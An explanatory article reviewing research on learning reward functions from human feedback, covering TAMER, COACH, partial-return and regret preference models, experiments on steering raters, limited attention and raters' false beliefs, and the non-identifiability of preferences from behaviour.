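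Nine people each used TAMER to train an agent to play Tetris. By their third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Algorithms that learned without a human needed many more games to reach that level, although the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

TAMER requires a person's scores to rank the actions correctly in each situation, though the scores don't have to make sense when added up. The people who praised every step along the path didn't rank the actions correctly, so a TAMER agent trained by one of them could wander back and forth. TAMER also works best if the person's standards don't change, but Knox and Stone suspected that people expect more from an agent as it improves.

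### COACH: the same step can earn praise and then blame

MacGlashan and colleagues confirmed that suspicion with their dog trainers, whose scores for the same step depended on how the dog had behaved before. They call this policy-dependent feedback, and designed an algorithm for it, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It interprets a score as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual. V is the average total if it acts as usual from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the agent's normal behaviour.

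Suppose an owner values a walk through the garden at 0, a long way round at 6 and a short way round at 10. The owner's wants never change, but the score for taking the long way round does:

| What the dog usually does | V | Score for the long way round |
|---|---|---|
| Walks through the garden | 0 | +6 |
| Takes the long way round | 6 | 0 |
| Takes the short way round | 10 | −4 |

Praise also fades as the agent learns. Suppose the right action is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and the dog chooses correctly with probability p. The right action then has an advantage of 10(1 − p), and the wrong one has an advantage of −10p. These are 8 and −2 when p is 0.2, and 1 and −9 when p is 0.9. The actions always differ in value by 10, but a researcher who compared the right action's early advantage with the wrong action's late one would find a gap of 17. Comparing the right action's late advantage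 with the wrong action's early one would give a gap of 3.

The true gap is 10, and the two scores differ by that amount whenever they come from the same stage of training. A regression could therefore handle this kind of feedback by giving the person a separate baseline for each stage. This correction is exact only when the choice doesn't affect what happens later. In longer tasks, Q also depends on the agent's next moves, so the gap can change as the agent improves.

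COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the score, instead of learning to predict the scores. MacGlashan's team showed why this matters using a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, with many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for staying, it drove forward. The reward was smaller than the total TAMER predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying until driving forward looked better. Under COACH, any praise for staying would have made staying more likely.

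The robot learned all five tested behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used techniques that COACH supports.

The advantage formula also describes ordinary people's feedback only roughly. It predicts a score of about zero for a dog that repeats its usual behaviour. But workers whose dog had always taken the same passable route gave its first step a clearly negative score on average, even lower than the score from workers whose dog had previously done well. They may have been annoyed that it wasn't improving. Ho's trainers gave higher scores than the formula predicts. After seven perfect days, the advantage of a correct step should be zero, but they still gave it about 0.43, nearly full praise. Feedback seems to combine a fairly stable judgement of the action with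 a comparison to recent behaviour, and the mix probably varies from person to person.

A single algorithm might handle several kinds of feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor. Shah, Halpern and colleagues prove there that a modified version converges whether people report the immediate reward, the advantage, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one.

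The proof for ones and zeros assumes that an agent can keep earning ones forever by behaving correctly. The dog in the yard can't, because its task ends at the house. Going home earns four ones, while each lap of the garden earns four ones and two zeros and can be repeated. With γ at 0.9, circling forever is worth 7.0 and going home 3.4, so the positive reward cycle returns. True advantage feedback would break the cycle, because once the dog always walked the loop, each step would be its normal behaviour and earn nothing.

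### What people believe about how an agent learns

How someone teaches an agent probably depends on what they think is going on inside it. *Grounding Insight* (2026) describes teachers as basing their roles and strategies on human-like assumptions about an agent rather than on its actual state. Most research has had to infer these assumptions from the feedback, but Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) asked people directly in *Can you see how I learn?*.

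The researchers first interviewed nine people who watched a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake. About half of the 264 statements from the interviews concerned the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions or how it learned. The researchers then showed 34 other people six videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning. After each video, participants answered one question on each of the four themes, for a total of 816 responses.

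These observers' estimates of the robots' progress rose much as actual performance did, but they disagreed about how the robots made decisions and learned. On decision-making, 90 statements described the robot as aiming for particular outcomes, sometimes by planning or calculating a route. Another 65 described it as relying on experience, 49 as acting at random or by trial and error, and 28 as making no decisions at all. On learning, 81 statements mentioned feedback or practice, 59 exploration and 27 some form of reasoning. Both robots actually adjusted their behaviour by trial and error, using numerical rewards, without planning ahead or reasoning.

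People's beliefs about how a robot learns could easily change their feedback. A person who thinks the robot reasons might praise a good move once, while one who thinks it learns by practice might praise the same move ten times. A researcher who added up the praise would conclude that the second person cared ten times as much about the move.

But Hilpert and colleagues didn't test this link, because their participants only watched the robot. The questions asked how the robot made decisions and learned, which may have encouraged people to credit it with more thought than they otherwise would. Everyone had also read a short introduction to reinforcement learning. A stronger test would give people different accounts of how the same robot learns and see whether they score its behaviour differently.

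### Reading one person's praise

One person praised the dog only for correct steps, and another with the same goal praised it for every step on the path. Taken literally, their praise implies that the first person wanted the dog to keep leaving the path and trampling the garden, and that the second wanted it to pace up and down outside, though neither behavior was part of their goal.

A communicative reading avoids this mistake by assuming that the person has a target behaviour in mind and that their feedback is evidence about it. The researcher then has to specify how that person's feedback relates to the target. Praise might mean that the action was correct, that the dog was in a permitted place, or that it was doing better than usual. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that feedback can concern a mistaken guess about the person's goal, a general preference,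 or the limits of acceptable help. It warns against treating these as interchangeable.

As with SABL, even the right rule may reveal only the target behaviour. In the yard, the correct route and a walk through the garden both take four steps, so an owner's feedback may not show how long a detour they would accept to protect the flowers. To find out, a researcher would need a yard where the path was longer than the walk through the garden.

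## Choosing between two clips: rival models of what a comparison reveals

Asking someone which of two clips they prefer avoids some of the ambiguity of praise, because the person only has to pick one. But each clip usually shows a segment, a short piece of a longer trajectory. The person might judge only what happens in the clip, or also consider the situation the agent ends up in. A researcher who assumes the wrong one can infer that people enjoy something they dislike.

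### Two ways to judge an unfinished run

The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the larger partial return R, which is the sum of the rewards within it. In the Bradley–Terry model, with the noise coefficient β set to 1, this gives

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ is the logistic function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour:

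P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

In an environment without chance events,

regret = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation, so regret is the reward it gave up by acting as it did. Regret is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to a table 40 seconds away, and each second reduces its reward by 0.1. In clip A, it heads straight for the table for 10 seconds. In clip B, it spends 10 seconds on a detour that takes 60 seconds in all.

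| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −1 | −1 |
| Time still needed to reach the table | 30 s | 50 s |
| Best reward still available | −3 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

The two clips earn the same reward, so the partial return model predicts that a rater will pick each one half the time. The regret model predicts that the rater will pick clip A 88% of the time.

Suppose a rater picks A 88% of the time, and a researcher wants to infer the rater's penalty for each second the agent takes. Under the regret model, B wastes 20 seconds, so a preference that strong implies a penalty of 0.1 per second. Under the partial return model, both clips incur the same time penalty because each lasts 10 seconds. The researcher therefore can't infer the penalty from this choice and has to attribute the preference to some other difference between the clips.

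That can lead to serious errors. Suppose the direct route crosses a pale rug, which the rater dislikes as much as a 10-second delay, a reward of −1. Clip A shows the robot crossing the rug, and the detour in clip B avoids it. Crossing is still worthwhile because it saves 20 seconds, so A's regret is still 0, while B's is now 1. A rater who follows the regret model will pick A 73% of the time. But in the partial return formula, the rug is the only difference between the clips, so the researcher will conclude that driving over it is worth +1, and a robot trained on that estimate would look for rugs to drive over.

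The opposite mistake also distorts the weights. A rater who judges by partial return will pick A only 27% of the time. A researcher who fits the regret model to those choices, and already knows that the penalty per second is 0.1, will estimate the penalty for the rug as 3 instead of 1.

When actions have chance outcomes, Knox and colleagues add up V* − Q* over the steps, where Q* is the expected total reward from taking the action and then behaving optimally. This is the advantage from COACH with its sign reversed, except that it compares each action with the best behaviour rather than the agent's usual behaviour. Buying a winning lottery ticket is better than not buying one under partial return, but under regret, buying a ticket is equally bad whether it wins or loses.

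Other models fall between these two or replace the best possible future with the one the rater expects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the reward the rater expects after it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a preference can reverse if the rater expects an unfinished run to continue badly. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model that requires less knowledge of the environment than regret, which assumes that raters can estimate how good each action was.

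### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that if raters follow the regret model exactly, and every pair of segments of a given length is compared an unlimited number of times, any reward function that fits the answers perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has zero regret, and every other segment has more. The optimal segments are therefore the ones that lose no more than half of their comparisons against any other segment, and together they show which actions are optimal in each situation. The result holds whether or not the raters' choices are noisy.

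The theorem guarantees the right behaviour but not the right weights. If rug penalties of 0.5 and 1.5 lead to the same routes everywhere in the kitchen, either one counts as correct under the theorem.

Partial return has no such guarantee. Knox and colleagues found three situations in which even unlimited answers may not reveal the best behaviour:

- The task can end sooner or later depending on what the agent does. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal a baseline added to every step, but here the baseline matters. If it changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, an agent that was supposed to hurry to the goal will do better by never reaching it.
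- Raters never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the safe option pays 0. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if it paid 9. In both cases raters prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, so their choices can't show whether to gamble.
- Each segment is only one step long. The choices then reveal nothing about how much the rater discounts later rewards.

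The partial return and regret models give identical predictions when a person compares two whole runs that start in the same place and finish the task, provided there are no chance events. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs partly for this reason, although it acknowledges that doing so makes it harder to tell which part of a run affected the choice.

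### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues used a game to find out which model describes people better. In the game, a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the trip. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. A coin on the road adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1.

The researchers taught these amounts to online workers and let them drive the van. They then showed each worker 40 to 50 pairs of clips, usually three moves long, and asked which was better. Workers could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers. Of 143 workers, they excluded 58 for their answers to a comprehension survey and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep at least once. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

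Because the researchers had set the reward function, they could test the feedback models without inferring it. They measured each model's loss on comparisons they hadn't used for fitting. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's answer. The last column converts the average loss back into a typical probability.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
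|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, return and end value, weighted freely | 0.548 | 58% |

If the answers are independent, this small gap makes the full set of 1,812 about 10³⁷ times as probable under regret as under partial return. But neither model predicts a single answer much better than a coin toss, partly because no model can get the loss for a "same" answer below 0.693. The researchers also chose many pairs because the two models disagreed on them, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

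The model in the last row has a separate weight for each part of the regret formula. Relative to a weight of 1 on the reward in the clip, people gave a weight of 0.94 to the value of the end state and −0.53 to the value of the start state. In the regret model these weights are 1, 1 and −1, and in the partial return model they are 1, 0 and 0. So people cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it collected on the way, but they adjusted for how good its starting position was only about half as much as the regret model does.

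*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch with partial return. Its five volunteers could see each clip's return, yet in some kinds of comparison most of them preferred the clip with the lower return. The paper's explanation is that a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or indirect, so the volunteers may have wanted something that the reward function left out. That is less likely in the delivery study because everyone had learned what the van was supposed to earn.

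### How well the van drove

Knox and colleagues then hid the true rewards from the learning algorithm and used each model to learn a reward function from people's answers. They worked out the best policy for each learned reward function and scored it by the true rewards, on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. Both models always led to scores above 0.9 with about 180 or more comparisons, but the regret model did so more often than the other model with about 18 to 90.

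The partial return model needed extra data to perform this well. In the first round of data collection, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so the answers couldn't show whether an extra move was good or bad. From those 1,437 answers, the partial return model learned a reward function whose policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's scored 0.999. The researchers collected a second round only to improve the partial return model's results, including pairs in which one trip ended sooner. When they removed just those pairs from the full dataset, the model's score fell back to −12.7.

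Tests of the learned reward functions on 100 new grids with the same rewards showed no significant difference between the models. The regret model also takes more computation, because V* depends on the reward function and the algorithm must re-estimate V* each time the weights change.

The regret model may also be the riskier one to use when a person doesn't choose clips by regret. In simulations, fitting a partial-return model to choices based on regret led to better driving than fitting a regret model to choices based on partial return. It therefore matters whether everyone judges clips in the same way.

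### One model for all fifty people

The study can't answer that question because Knox and colleagues fitted the models to everyone's answers together. They acknowledge making the "convenient-but-flawed assumption" that different people's preferences can simply be combined.

The average weight of −0.53 on the start could mean that everyone adjusted for the start about half as much as regret requires, or that about half of the people followed regret and the rest ignored the start. The regret model could also fit best overall even if 10 of the 50 people judged clips purely by partial return. A researcher who applied it to those ten would get their weights wrong, as in the rug example.

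The researchers had assigned everyone the same rewards, so any differences between people would probably reflect strategy, understanding or noise rather than what they wanted. Each person gave an average of 36 answers, so fitting each person separately would be imprecise, but partial pooling could give a rough idea of how much people's strategies vary.

### Teaching people to follow the model

A researcher can try to get people to follow a chosen preference model instead of looking for one that already fits them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They randomly assigned people to a group steered towards partial return, a group steered towards regret or a control group.

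First, the researchers displayed the relevant quantity next to each clip. Across both rounds of data collection, 64 people saw the partial return, 65 saw the regret and its components, and 50 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell people to use the numbers. Calculating the numbers requires the reward function that researchers normally want to infer, so this was a proof of concept.

Second, they trained people to use one of the models, with 10 people in each group. The partial return group learned to calculate the "score so far". The regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Because the two clips in each pair started in the same place, this score was enough to rank them by regret. People practised on other maps and received corrections. They were then shown 50 pairs without any numbers on the screen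 and asked which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned.

Third, they changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched a noiseless version of the target model. In the new-game version, people learned the rule with the van, then applied it to a spaceship game with different rewards.

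| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
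| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Both showing people the numbers and training them worked in the original game. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In all four control groups, people's choices already matched regret better than partial return. This supports the earlier finding, but it also left less room for improvement.

Training in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired participants too much. The regret group did report more difficulty concentrating than the partial return group (2.4 compared with 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less confidence in their calculations (4.6 compared with 6.0).

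In another version, the van could enter tunnels that took it to a random exit. Regret then differs from a rule that also counts the luck of where the van comes out. The researchers wrote a question to encourage each rule, but neither question significantly shifted choices towards the intended rule. The one meant to encourage people to count luck ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") made their choices fit regret better instead.

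The p-values are again probably too small, because the tests treat each answer as independent and most groups had only nine or ten people. The researchers also replaced people who failed the comprehension checks. In the main training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

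In most cases, the steered groups' answers also led to reward functions that produced good driving more often. Training in partial return was the main exception. The people trained this way followed the rule much more closely, but the partial return model learned worse reward functions from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a lack of pairs in which one trip reached the destination early. Adding 50 such comparisons with simulated answers improved the results, which suggests that getting people to follow a model doesn't remove the limits on what that model can identify.

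### Changing the answer without changing the want

One objection is that this training teaches people to give answers that suit the model. Someone who has to say which path has the higher "score so far" is no longer choosing the path they like better. People in the training experiment noticed the difference. On a scale where 7 meant they always agreed that the path with the higher score was better, the partial return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group averaged 6.3.

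Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aren't trying to alter anyone's reward function, only how people use it to choose between clips. In the rug example, a rater would pick the clip that crosses the rug 27% of the time after training in partial return, and 73% of the time after training in regret. If the researcher uses the model that matches the training each time and already knows the penalty for each second, they will infer the same rug penalty, 1, from both sets of answers.

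In the main experiments, each model best fitted the answers of the group steered towards it. The researchers take this as evidence that the interventions did not simply teach people more about the game's rewards, because in that case one group's answers should have fitted both models best.

That is good evidence that people learned a rule, but it doesn't show that training leaves their own preferences unchanged. The researchers had given the participants the rewards to work with, so the participants had no personal reason to care whether the van drove over bricks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people without a settled preference may also construct one from cues in the situation. A question about "immediate outcomes" could therefore lead someone to a different view of rugs than a question about "decision-making" would.

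A stronger test would use a task in which people have their own priorities. The researchers would train half of them in partial return and half in regret, then infer each person's weights using the model that person was trained in. If training affects only how people express what they want, the two groups should have similar weights on average. If the partial return group minded rugs more, the training would probably have changed what they wanted, or at least what they paid attention to.

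If the method passed that test, it would be useful for comparing individuals. Two people who have learned the same rule are less likely to answer differently because of strategy, so a difference in their answers is better evidence that they want different things.

### Differences that raters don't notice

Both models assume that raters take in everything relevant about the clips. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption. Paying attention takes effort, so a large difference between two options can have little effect on the choice if it is hard to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

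ln(P / (1 − P)) = η + β × (reward of A − reward of B)

The noise coefficient β now depends on the comparison as well as the person. It is high when the important difference is easy to spot and low when it is hard. The default η covers influences unrelated to the options' merits, such as which one appears first.

A 50–50 split can mean that two clips are about equally good or that raters missed the difference. A researcher using the usual model would conclude in both cases that the rewards are nearly equal.

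Uneven attention can reverse the inferred ranking of two clips even when the majority choice is correct for every pair. Suppose clip A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People pick A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, because only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of these comparisons gives scores of about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B's clear win over C raises B's score above A's, although most people pick A over B.

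Xing proves that more comparisons of the same kind can't solve the problem. If the defaults can take any value, every possible set of rewards fits the choices perfectly. Without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair will fit, given suitable levels of attention. Low attention also makes each answer much less informative. Halving β roughly quadruples the number of answers a researcher needs to tell which of two options is better.

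The model also makes comparisons of people's trade-offs unreliable, because β cancels out of the ratio between two weights only if it is the same for every pair of clips. Suppose a rater's true weights are −0.1 per second and −0.5 per spill, so a spill is as bad as a five-second delay. The clips are blurry, and β is 1 for pairs that differ only in time but 0.2 for pairs that differ only in spills. The fitted weights will both be −0.1, as if the rater would accept a spill to save just over a second. A rater with the same true weights but better eyesight would seem to care more about spills.

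Xing tested the theory on two existing datasets. In 15,001 votes comparing chatbots, the win rates did not fit any single set of scores, and the mismatch was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could cause this mismatch, but Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from people with different tastes could too.

Each choice in the second dataset has a known right answer. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A one-step difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive, so at that difference they would choose correctly about 61% and 94% of the time, respectively. If these had been choices between robots, the most sensitive person would seem to care six times as much about the difference as the least sensitive.

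People also took longer when the bars were closer to equally good, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times might therefore help show how much better one option seemed to someone, which a single choice hardly reveals. For each extra second people spent looking at one bar rather than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, almost as large an increase as for a one-step improvement in the bar. But people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

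These results fit the model but don't show that attention is the cause. The sixfold range could also come from differences in eyesight or effort, and because it is a range across people, a single noise level for each person could represent it. The model's distinctive assumption is that β changes from one comparison to another for the same person. A researcher could test this by showing the same spill from a distance in some clips and close up in others. If the close-up makes a rater much more likely to reject the run, either the distant view hid something the rater cared about or the close-up made the spill seem more important.

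## Raters who are mistaken about the world, and why feedback alone may not reveal it

A rater can notice everything in a clip and still misunderstand it. Most methods of reward inference assume that raters know how the world responds to the agent's actions. When researchers changed people's beliefs about those responses in a randomised trial, the feedback changed although the goal stayed the same. False beliefs are hard to correct for because they can produce exactly the same feedback as an unusual preference, and more feedback of the same kind won't show which one is the cause.

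### An elf, a cookie and some holes

Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), asked 211 people to help plan walks for Elfie, an elf who had to cross a grid and reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The researchers calculated the best routes using rewards of −1 for each step, +10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. They did this for both stable ground, where Elfie never slips, and slippery ground, where every tile beside a hole gives her a one-in-three chance of sliding in. They chose maps where the best routes on stable and slippery ground were very different.

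Each participant got either grassy or icy maps at random. After baseline questions and a practice game, a random half read new information saying that the ground was stable and the cliff edges were completely safe. The rest read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, from 1 to 5, and gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her plan again. They never saw her carry out a plan, so watching her couldn't change their beliefs partway through.

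The researchers scored each person's feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best ones for slippery ground rather than stable ground, so a higher score means more caution. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the messages' effect on feedback passed through beliefs about slipping. This indirect effect is the product of two numbers: how far the safe message moved the slip rating, and how much feedback changed with the slip rating among people who had read the same message. The direct effect is the difference in feedback that remains between people who read different messages but gave the same slip rating.

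| In standard deviations | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe message on the slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution per unit of slip rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

On the grassy maps, the safe message made feedback less cautious by 0.593 standard deviations through beliefs about slipping, and by another 0.475 in other ways. Beliefs therefore account for about 56% of the total effect on these maps. They account for about 33% on the icy maps, though the effects through beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of map.

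Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the trial is strong evidence that the messages changed people's feedback. How much of that change came through beliefs is less certain, because beliefs can't be randomly assigned. A timid person might rate slipping as more likely and also prefer wide detours, which would inflate the indirect effect, although the baseline measures should remove some of this bias. The direct effect might include compliance, as well as beliefs that a single five-point question failed to capture. The researchers worded the messages as facts about the ground, not as orders, but one began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other with "Relax", and some participants may have treated them as instructions.

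The effects of beliefs and messages did not differ significantly across the three kinds of feedback. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching from comparisons to corrections, for example, wouldn't remove the problem. That seems likely, but as with the Set players' weights, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none.

The trial is also limited as evidence about real robots. About 97% of the participants were affiliated with one university, and most were undergraduates. The messages were blunt, whereas real misconceptions are often subtle, and participants couldn't learn from seeing Elfie slip. The researchers also didn't infer anyone's reward function from the feedback, so the trial doesn't show how much false beliefs would distort the weights. However, the rewards they used for planning can be used to work out an example.

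### Four extra steps

Suppose a rater sends Elfie four steps out of her way to avoid one tile beside a hole. Each step costs 1 point, so avoiding the tile must be worth more than 4 points to this rater. They may simply dislike seeing her at the edge by that much. Or they may not mind edges at all but believe that the chance of slipping there is above about 4%, because a 4% chance of losing 100 points costs 4 points on average. (The threshold falls to about 3.6% if a fall also costs her the cookie. Both figures ignore discounting.)

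If e is the rater's dislike of an edge tile and p is the chance of slipping that they believe in, the detour shows only that

e + 100p > 4

Longer detours would narrow down the total but wouldn't show how much of it is dislike and how much is fear of slipping. If the rater accepts a detour of six steps and refuses one of eight, the total is between 6 and 8. The rater could have a dislike of 7 and no fear of slipping, no dislike and a belief that the chance of slipping is 7%, or a dislike of 3 and a belief that the chance is 4%. All three raters would give the same feedback on every map with the same kind of ground. The 100 for a fall is also an assumption about the rater, because someone who minds a fall twice as much and thinks it half as likely would make the same choices.

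If the ground is stable, the rater who dislikes edges still wants Elfie to take the detour, but the rater who only feared a fall would prefer the short route once they knew it was safe. A method that assumes raters know the ground is stable will attribute all 7 points to dislike of edges, so Elfie will keep taking a detour that the second rater wanted only to avoid a fall.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the ground is slippery, with a one-in-three chance of falling, but the rater thinks it is stable and approves of passing one edge tile to save four steps. If the method assumes that the rater knew the risk, it will infer that a third of the penalty for a fall is less than the 4 points saved, which puts the penalty below 12 points instead of 100. An agent trained on that estimate would take serious risks to save a few steps.

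A false belief does more harm the more it changes people's choices. Hong and Bhatia simulated people who underestimated how often an agent would go the wrong way, in worlds where this happened 30% of the time. Errors in the inferred reward followed the change in the simulated people's behaviour more closely than the size of their mistake about the world. In the elf's case, a rater who puts the chance of slipping at 20% when it is 33% still accepts a four-step detour, while one who puts it at 3% when it is 5% refuses the detour, even though the second rater's estimate is much closer.

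### Firm ground and a clumsy agent

A rater might instead trust the ground but think that Elfie is clumsy. The formula stays the same, with p as the chance that she missteps. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people's choices between clips depend on beliefs of this kind. (Beliefs about how an agent learns, which may affect praise, are a separate matter.)

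Their model differs from the regret model in assuming that the rater judges a choice by how well they expect the agent to behave afterward, rather than by how well an optimal agent would behave. Taking a short road along a cliff is a good choice for a car that drives perfectly, but a bad one for a car that tends to drift. If the rater expects the car to drift, a researcher using the regret model might wrongly conclude that the rater dislikes cliff roads or short journeys.

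The same model raises the question of what raters should believe. If they approve of the cliff road because they imagine a perfect driver, a car trained on their feedback may take that road and fall off. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and a simulated agent on a grid with a cliff. The agent sometimes acted at random, and the raters could be wrong about how often. The table shows the agent's average return after training, with the best result for each agent in bold.

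| Raters' assumed error rate | Agent's true rate: 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four cases. But the agent that erred 10% of the time did better with raters who imagined a perfect agent, and a larger mistake in the raters' beliefs wasn't always worse than a smaller one. For the agent that erred 30% of the time, the gain from correct beliefs was small. The paper also proves a limit on the damage in a simplified case where raters compare single steps without noise. If a rater's belief about the value of one action is off by δ from the ideal, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

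The researchers then tried to change real people's beliefs about a simulated self-driving car. One group watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car did it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, safer driving.

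Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded inattentive participants and balanced the groups. Those who saw the crash favoured the safer clips more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. A randomly chosen person who saw the crash would have given more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person who saw good driving about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about, so it provides less evidence about raters who are unsure.

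Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car, noting that people who had seen the crash wrote less favourably about its abilities. But a crash video could also make people care more about safety in general, and the experiment can't rule that out. Asking the same people to compare clips of a different car, with a driver they trusted, would help separate the two explanations. If those who had seen the crash were still more cautious than the other group, the video probably changed more than their opinion of the first car.

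### Any reward function fits any behaviour

So far the rater has been sensible, with an uncertain belief and an uncertain dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem becomes much worse if a researcher assumes nothing about how people act on what they want. They define a planner as a map from reward functions to behaviour, which includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. Giving feedback is also behaviour, so a feedback model is a planner too.

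Researchers see the behaviour and want to work back to the planner and the reward function. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof is to pick a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit a person's behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants:

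| Planner | Reward function | What the rater would want |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what they do |
| Fully anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | To do anything but what they do |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing |

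Less artificial pairs have the same problem. Suppose a sensible account is that the rater wants Elfie to be safe and gives fairly good advice. If we reverse the signs of both the reward function and the planner, we get a rater who would say all the same things, but who wants her to fall and is terrible at giving advice for that purpose.

Further observation can't determine the person's reward function, because the argument already assumes that the researcher knows what the person would do in every situation. An agent that has to act anyway has no safe policy, because whichever one it follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

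Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject the degenerate pairs, because they are always close to the simplest explanation available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone need only be slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the indifferent planner needs only the behaviour and a reward of zero.

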